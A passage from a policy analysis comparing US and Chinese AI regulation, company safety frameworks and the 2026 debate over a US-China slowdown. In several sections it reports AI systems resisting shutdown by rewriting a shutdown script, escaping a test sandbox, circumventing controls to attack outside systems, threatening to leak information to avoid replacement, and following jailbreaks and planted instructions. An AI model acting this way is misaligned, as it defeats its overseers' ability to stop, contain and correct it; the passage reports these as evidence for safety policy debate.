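| Severe risks covered | None specifically in binding rules; several in guidance | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
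| Duty to publish a safety framework | None | None | California now; New York from January 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Illegal content and general cybersecurity incidents | No public process | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Outside audit | Regulators review companies' own assessments | Voluntary promise by six companies | Illinois from January 2028 |
| Penalties | Suspension or removal of the service; fines under other laws | None for refusing a review, though export controls are an implied threat | Up to $1 million per violation in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
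| Open-weight models | Must register if offered to the Chinese public as a service | Exempt | No exemption in California |
| Openness of the process | Published rules and lists of registered services, but no list of rejections | Unpublished rules and a classified test | Published laws and company safety frameworks |

The federal column is the least certain because its evidence comes from leaks and from a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The state column has the firmest evidence on legal duties, but most of those duties are too new to tell how strictly officials will enforce them.

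### The exemption for Chinese models

The White House arrangement leaves out open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. The Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese AI models therefore face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. The administration had opposed regulation because it might help China, but it now reviews American companies' closed models while Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen go unreviewed. A chatbot built on Kimi K3 would have to pass a government check before public release in China, but not in the United States.

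Some experts think this gives Chinese developers an advantage. Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, expected the exemption to help Chinese open-source companies. But the exemption also covers American open-weight models, and the arrangement probably couldn't have covered the Chinese ones anyway, because it relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that the arrangement was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. A review also can't recall a model's weights once a company has published them.

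A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, defends the exemption, arguing that open models let federal agencies adapt their systems without depending on one supplier. The piece still calls for developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, and for testing of high-risk uses.

The exemption may not last. Officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models to the arrangement, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The administration had also discussed making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches and putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. By September it had done neither, after domestic technology companies objected.

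### What "heavier" could mean

By number of national rules, China almost certainly regulates AI more than the United States. It has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Including every state law might put the United States ahead. But a raw count is a poor measure because it gives a rule about labelling images the same weight as the whole registration system.

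The cost of compliance is harder to compare. In China, a start-up with $2 million in revenue that has trained its own small chatbot must check thousands of samples of training data, mark at least a thousand test answers and wait for the regulator before it can open the chatbot to the public. In California, the same start-up would have no obligations under SB 53 because it falls below both of the law's thresholds. China almost certainly imposes the higher cost on companies like this one.

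For a frontier developer, regulation could cost more in the United States than in China. If a leading model earns $20 million a day, taking it off the market for two weeks costs $280 million, which would pay for a great deal of test marking. But such withdrawals may prove rare, and Chinese developers can also lose months of sales while they wait for approval, so it isn't clear which country's rules cost its top developers more.

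China has the stronger legal power to block a release. Its regulators have undisputed authority to keep an unregistered service from the public, while the White House has disclaimed any such power and US export controls might not survive a serious court challenge. But the United States has the clearer record of stopping a frontier model over a severe risk. In June 2026, American officials used the powers they had against one of the world's most capable models because of its capabilities. Chinese regulators are better known for holding back chatbots over what they might say.

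The United States regulates severe AI risks more than China does. California's law names the main ones and covers models that a company uses only internally, which China's registration rules leave out. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers similar dangers but is not binding. The American lead in legal duties will probably last unless Congress overrides the states. It is much less certain that those duties have made any model safer, because developers set their own thresholds and the federal test is classified.

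The secrecy of the US federal rules also gives Beijing an easy reply. Before the September talks between the two governments, China's state broadcaster asked in a post whether Washington should first publish the rules it uses to identify dangerous models and submit its own companies to outside audits. Illinois will soon require such audits. The federal rules remain secret, while any developer can read the standards Chinese officials use to judge a chatbot.

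## What Chinese companies do about severe risks

China's binding rules don't specifically require tests for severe risks, so companies decide for themselves how far to follow the state's guidance on them.

The claim about Chinese companies is that they do very little about severe risks. This is hard to check, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests for these risks and keeps the results private from one that never tests. Safety grades and published policies mostly show what a company discloses. Outside tests show how its models behave, but they cover only a few models and dangers.

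### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of American and Chinese developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, where 4 is an A, 1 is a D and 0 is an F.

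| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F | C- |
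| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to the claim about companies. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, checks by outside experts and rewards for people who report security flaws. All three Chinese companies failed, as did Mistral, because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Elon Musk's xAI barely passed, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its testing.

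No company did well on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and described both as racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of permanently losing control of it.

The Chinese companies did better on current harms, where reviewers looked at models' safety benchmark results and each company's record of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI, which reviewers criticised partly for harms to children.

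Much of the index measures disclosure. Companies gain credit for publishing their whistleblowing policies and the standing instructions they give their chatbots, for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and they have the five highest overall scores. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to reward. DeepSeek, which got an F, would have got the same grade if it had run excellent tests in secret. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

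The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American norms. It concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so some of the few points they earned came from obeying the law. The institute called it "complete passivity" to leave the existential dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. The guidance isn't binding, which strengthens that criticism.

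Reviewers found some independent effort. They credited Z.ai with building safety research into its products and with having some protection against threats from models it uses internally. They judged Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. They also thought Alibaba had responded properly to an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

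The index has no grades for Moonshot, ByteDance, Baidu or Tencent, and its evidence stops on June 3, 2026.

### Promises to test

Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks, to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three had published a framework. Five of the other 17 signatories hadn't either. The Chinese signatories have the worse record, but three companies are too few to show much about China as a whole.

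A wider group of 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the December 2024 pledge. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests would include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and checks on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Readers have disagreed about whether the pledge was meant to address catastrophic risks or mainly political content. Red teaming and alignment are terms from frontier safety work, which supports the first reading, but a company can also red-team a chatbot to see whether it will criticise the Party.

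A new version in July 2025 made the generous reading more plausible. Five more companies joined, and signatories promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. The companies also promised to fix the problems they find. The Seoul commitments require companies to identify dangers that would stop a release, but the promises that Zhang and colleagues quote don't identify any.

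Only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues.

Chinese companies publish more about other kinds of safety than about severe risks. The World Internet Conference lists white papers by Baidu on securing AI infrastructure, by Alibaba Cloud on the security of its model platform, and by Huawei on security and privacy. Business customers want to know that their data is safe from theft, but they have less reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

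*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar documents across a wider range of products. It recorded 45 kinds of information on each of 30 prominent AI agents, using public material up to the end of 2025. Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China, and only one of those, from Z.ai, had a safety framework, compared with 14 of the other 25.

Their definition of a framework is looser than the Future of Life Institute's. It includes general statements such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which probably explains why they credit Z.ai with a framework and the institute does not. They had two native Chinese speakers look for documents published only in Mandarin, so language probably doesn't account for the gap, though this search would miss a company's internal policies.

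Staufer and colleagues found information on only one of eight safety topics for Moonshot's agent, which tied for last place with Manus, whose developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight. But most developers disclosed little about safety, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal test results.

### DeepSeek's new policy

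On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company says a growing body of research suggests that frontier models may already have the potential to cause such harm. Five months earlier, DeepSeek had received an F for safety frameworks, partly because it had none. The new document has the main parts of a safety framework. It names dangerous capabilities, describes tests for them and sets out what the company will do with the results.

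DeepSeek decides separately whether to release a model's weights and whether to offer the model through its own website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, based on how a new model compares with its competitors in each area of risk.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
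| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models available only through controlled services | Analyse the risks against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce them and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models available only through controlled services | Show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get the committee's approval |

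If DeepSeek trained a model that hacked better than any open-weight model but worse than the best closed ones, the model would be in L2 for cyberattacks. The engineers who wanted to publish it would have to analyse what an attacker could do with it and convince the committee. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can withhold the weights, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The company also tests whether its safeguards work, whether a model can misbehave and whether it tends to. The tendency matters because a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it rarely tries to.

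刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. This testing is at least part of the concrete fix that the China Media Project found missing in 2025, though it doesn't stop anyone from retraining a downloaded model.

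One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors release. If another company publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 and avoid the committee without becoming any safer. In defense of this approach, DeepSeek adds little danger by publishing a model no more capable than what anyone can already download. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release would loosen the requirements for all of them. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem, since its requirements also depend partly on what competitors do.

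DeepSeek also judges its own work. Its committee has at least seven members from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek keeps the evidence for a safety margin in internal records. 刘 doubts whether such commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The Future of Life Institute has similarly criticised American frameworks for often lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who can stop a release.

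Leading American companies have gone further in restricting training. DeepSeek's tiers govern the release of a finished model, whereas Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as 刘 notes.

DeepSeek may have had foreign as well as domestic reasons for adopting the policy. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, and the policy shares the term "systemic risk" with European law. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), the policy also draws on Chinese work, namely the red lines in the second version of a template by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. This suggests that people in China who work on severe risks can influence a leading developer even without a law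 to back them.

Other Chinese companies took smaller steps in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. A staged release gives a developer time to notice problems before everyone has access. None of these steps is a safety framework, but they weaken the claim that Chinese companies only do what the registration rules require.

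### Tests inside China

DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for severe risks well before it published a policy. Zhang and colleagues mention evaluations of whether the models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, whose results DeepSeek never released. The *South China Morning Post* first reported the tests, citing unnamed sources, and DIGITIMES notes that their scope and timing are unknown. The reported tests are evidence against the strongest form of the company claim, that DeepSeek took no interest in such dangers, but they don't show that the testing was good or that the results influenced any release.

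Chinese companies may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about risks. Experts cited by DIGITIMES said that Beijing watches for potential threats from AI, so companies are discreet about them to avoid damaging confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs a nonprofit on AI governance in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite incentive, because publishing risk reports helps them raise money. If Sun is right, counts of published evaluations exaggerate the difference in how much testing the two countries' companies do.

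Chinese institutes test models too, but they often protect the companies' reputations. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that the institute anonymised most of its reported results. A hospital choosing between Qwen and GLM would learn little from these results, and a developer whose bad result was anonymised would face no public pressure to improve.

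The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven risk areas in 2025 and reported that none had crossed its red lines. According to an assessment that Zhang and colleagues cite, its evaluations have moved closer to those in the United States and Britain and share some of their methods. The laboratory's work shows that China has people who can test for severe risks, but not that DeepSeek or Moonshot employs such people or listens to them.

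Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing has tested AI models in simulated computer systems. The World Internet Conference reports that some models exceeded their permissions and some kept going after a human told them to stop.

Recent findings from Concordia AI's platform for monitoring frontier models are worrying. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. It presents these as trends in frontier AI, so they don't show that Chinese developers are worse than others.

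In late November, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of test cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model, because people who run it themselves don't have the hosted service's guardrails. In the test, rewriting one file was enough to avoid a shutdown, whereas most real operators could also switch off the machine. DeepSeek published its policy about a week later. The test may have influenced the timing, but a company would probably need longer than a week to write such a policy and set up a committee.

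### Tests by foreign governments

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

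The gap is too large to dismiss just because an American agency measured it, and it agrees with informal tests in which the China Media Project got weapons instructions from DeepSeek and Qwen models. But it supports a narrower conclusion than "Chinese companies neglect safety". CAISI compared DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have two of the highest scores in the safety index. A comparison with xAI might have looked quite different. DeepSeek has also released newer models, including V4, so the percentages describe its record in 2025, not its current products.

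In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to The Straits Times. A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment where testers can see what a model would do without letting it affect anything real. A model that can get out of one is dangerous to test and even harder to supervise once thousands of people are running their own copies.

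American models have failed in the same way, with worse consequences. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had circumvented their controls and reached the company's systems. In three incidents that Anthropic investigated, its own models reached and affected outside systems during cybersecurity tests because the test environments were misconfigured. In an earlier Anthropic experiment set in fictional companies, models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. These failures are serious evidence that a developer's long safety framework doesn't ensure its models are under control.

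OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own incidents, while the news about Kimi K3 came from British researchers. Disclosing an attack lets other developers learn from it. The World Internet Conference's experts, some of whom work for Chinese developers, cite both American companies' accounts as evidence that models can cross the boundaries of a test.

Strict safeguards can also hinder cyber defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Analysts studying malicious code have to ask many of the same questions as people writing it. A low refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of neglect, though complying with 94% of plainly malicious requests seems to serve no legitimate purpose.

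### Company or country?

In a rough comparison of the index scores, safety practices vary more by company than by country. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice as large. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average falls to just under 1, a quarter of a grade above the Chinese one. Europe has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, yet its only company in the index came last.

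Chinese companies still score well below the three American leaders. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which no American company did. One likely reason is that California requires its largest developers to publish safety frameworks, while China has no such requirement. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If China adopted a similar requirement, as Zhang and colleagues propose, Chinese companies' scores for frameworks would probably rise quickly, whether or not their models became safer.

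"Neglect" describes some Chinese companies better than others. It fits Moonshot best, because the company had disclosed so little by the end of 2025 and because of how its model behaved in the British test, but nobody has graded Moonshot as thoroughly as the others. The word also fit DeepSeek in 2025, at least for its safeguards against misuse. DeepSeek now has a more detailed policy than any that reviewers found at Z.ai or Alibaba, and the real test of that policy will be whether the company ever withholds a model's weights. Z.ai and Alibaba lag well behind the American leaders but have done too much for "ignore" to be accurate. Still, Z.ai is the one that promised a framework in Seoul, and it had not published one two years later by the institute's stricter definition.

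Because of these differences, the argument that American restraint would only make room for dangerous Chinese models is stronger for some companies than for others. If customers replaced an Anthropic model with one from DeepSeek or Moonshot, the new model's developer would probably have done less to test and protect it. But the index gives little reason to expect a loss of safety from replacing an xAI model with one from Z.ai or Alibaba.

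## Whether China would join a slowdown

Even if every Chinese developer adopted a policy like DeepSeek's, American opponents of a pause could still make their main argument, that China would keep going while the United States paused. The best evidence on what China would do comes from autumn 2026, when the head of a leading American company proposed a slowdown and Chinese officials, journalists and scientists replied.

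### What Amodei asked for

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). His larger aim, as quoted in The News International, was a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would "require cooperation with China".

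More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress points out that the letter left the means undefined.

Amodei paired his slowdown plan with proposed restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, stop smugglers, and block Chinese companies from remotely using data centres in other countries. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model). He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. His company,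 Anthropic, takes the same view in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which urges America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Even an equal slowdown favours whoever is ahead. Suppose Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, and both countries halve the speed at which their models improve. The Chinese laboratories would then need 18 months to reach the level the Americans have today. If chip controls slowed the Chinese side further, the gap would grow. The News International notes that some analysts already regard those controls as a kind of pacing that Washington forces on China.

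### What the government and its media replied

In the Chinese government's public answer on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Global Times reports that he was responding to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American national security.

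State media were much more hostile. *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, ran several long articles within a week, most of them attacking the Americans' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers. Zhang also thought talk of a slowdown suited Anthropic's plans to sell shares, because the company could present weaker revenue growth as responsible leadership. *Global Times* pointed out that Anthropic was still buying enormous amounts of computing power and that OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the month.

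Those are fair reasons for suspicion, and David Sacks voiced the same suspicion in Washington when he called the proposal "regulatory capture". But they don't show that Amodei was insincere. A company that wants everyone to slow down, but fears losing if it slows down alone, would also keep buying chips. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is more than its Chinese critics had predicted.

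Several experts quoted in Global Times cited American rivalry with China as a reason to distrust any call for restraint. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that containing China was taking up so much of Washington's attention that safety might be pushed aside (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The industry analyst Ma Jihua told the same reporter that the United States would not constrain China's progress in AI. Ma also said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

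Ma's complaint is nearly the same as Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause. Each man expects the other country to cheat or refuse and treats that expectation as a reason to carry on. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor at the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, traces the distrust back further, arguing that three American administrations in a row have treated China as the most important competitor in AI despite their other differences.

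The agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because an editor at a Party newspaper chose whom to quote. None of them spoke for the government, but their position was consistent with the Foreign Ministry's. The Carnegie researchers Zhuang and Sheehan, who read the official replies, also found that the anger was mostly about what Amodei had written about China.

### State television's two conditions

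Around the start of September, before Amodei's essay appeared, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post setting out terms for talking about AI. American and Chinese officials were preparing for talks at the time, and many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions.

One condition was that the two sides separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The other was that Washington show its rules work equally well against American companies. The post asked whether, before asking China to restrict models, the United States should investigate its own companies, disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work, and submit them to outside audits.

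The Center for American Progress thinks the demand about American companies is mostly met already. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and Illinois has an audit law. That assessment seems generous, because Washington's own rules are secret and outsiders can't tell how well they work. The demand for a definition is harder to meet. A model that finds flaws in software is both a security threat and a commercial product, so either government could draw the line between the two to protect whatever its own companies do best.

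The same post mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Although it is only a phrase in a post, it is the most encouraging one in any of the Chinese replies, because a government that rejected every limit would have no reason to let its broadcaster suggest one. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Xi had made a similar complaint in July, in the speech in which he asked for AI to stay under human control. He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others.

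### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts gave a more detailed answer on December 2, at a forum on AI governance held by universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays about the pace of AI. According to Faisal, who relays the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the forum, Amodei proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities and letting an American safety body block unsafe jumps. Amodei also wanted a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

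Gao Wen explained his remark that "development is paramount" by saying that regulators should not hold back AI because of "one concern or another". But he made an exception in the same article for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

A rule written for Gao's exception might serve some of the purposes of Amodei's speed limit, because an AI system that builds its own successors could change their goals. But Amodei wants to slow the whole process in advance, while Gao would restrict a system once it showed the dangerous ability. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If he is right, Gao's restrictions could come too late.

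Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than company chiefs, to set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with new designs, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports regulation more than speed, since aircraft can't fly until their maker satisfies the regulator.

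Gao advises the government on AI strategy, so his opposition is better evidence of official thinking than a newspaper's choice of analysts. But he was giving his own view at a university event. The panellists also thought China and the United States could cooperate on safety.

### What the two governments agreed

Official talks on AI safety between China and the United States had stopped for two years before 2026, though Chinese and Western experts held about a dozen unofficial rounds from 2023 onwards, by Thorbecke's count. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Officials at those meetings in New York talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

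Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two outcomes on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither government announced a slowdown. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

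China had no American offer of a slowdown to reject, because before the summit American officials had suggested something much weaker than pacing. Reuters reported that they wanted to ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Around the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

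The two sides don't even use the same name for their dialogue. China calls it an AI dialogue, while *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, although superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human abilities.

The incident channel could help with accidents like the Hugging Face attack. If an American company's test agent escaped and started breaking into a Chinese power company's servers, a quick call could persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But officials would first have to know which incidents deserve a call, who should answer it and what happens next. As of mid-November, the governments had published none of this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Gong suggested in Hong Kong that the two sides start by agreeing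 on what counts as an AI accident.

### What happened in November

Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, but it isn't clear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Kanchwala, again citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that there was no sign in Shenzhen of further AI talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December.

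The American side described the leaders' meeting as a success. jacquesthibs quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would be a real commitment if both armed forces followed it, but it would not limit how fast companies improve AI.

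China's less detailed account has Xi calling on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it names no safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that America opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. At that meeting, Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept common rules.

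BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened export limits on advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. If that is correct, Chinese officials who suspect that safety talks and containment go together had a new example of this.

### Does Beijing reject every slowdown?

One interpretation is that China would refuse any slowdown, whoever proposed it. The strongest evidence for this is China's current push to develop and use AI. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes putting AI to use a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI, the technology that most worries supporters of a slowdown. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as trying to close the gap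 with Anthropic.

China's AI industry does not sound as if it is preparing to stop. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covered "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by people from leading Chinese universities and technology companies. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

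China's drive for adoption is weaker evidence that it would refuse a slowdown than its research on self-improvement. A factory can install today's AI agents without anyone training a stronger model, so China could meet its adoption targets and still accept a limit on frontier training. A slowdown might even suit a government whose main aim is to spread existing technology through the economy. The self-improvement research is harder to reconcile with a slowdown, though American laboratories were doing the same kind of work while their chief executives asked for one.

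Xi has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, a role for the United Nations, and shared rules and technical standards, but a slowdown is not part of that programme. *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for a slowdown either. This silence is only weak evidence that China is unwilling, because the country that is behind has the least reason to propose a slowdown first. Doing so would look like an admission that it was losing.

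### Or only this one?

The other reading is that Beijing rejected a particular slowdown plan that American companies wrote, that came with measures to hold China back, and that the American government itself opposed. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after years of narrowing the gap.

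This fits the wording of the replies better. The Foreign Ministry objected to fear-mongering, state television asked for equal treatment, and Gong Ke objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government on the dangers themselves.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further and signed calls for limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists in signing a statement on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In October 2025 both men signed the call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, which would be a much stricter limit than anything Amodei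 proposed.

Yi Zeng has made a similar case in state media. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with him under a headline that included "Better slow than sorry". Zeng argued that safety should be the top priority because people might be unable to understand or control a superintelligence. China Daily added that his views weren't necessarily its own.

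Signatures like these show that Chinese scientists can publicly support limits without the state stopping them, and that some respected scientists close to power do. They don't show that officials agree. Gao Wen, another respected scientist close to power, said the opposite.

The Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to consider a deal. The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese laboratory, because it believes it can manage its own laboratories. If so, a slowdown that bound OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce a risk that China can't address through domestic regulation. This argument is inferred from the Party's interests, and there is little direct evidence of what its leaders think.

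### Chip controls as an obstacle or as leverage

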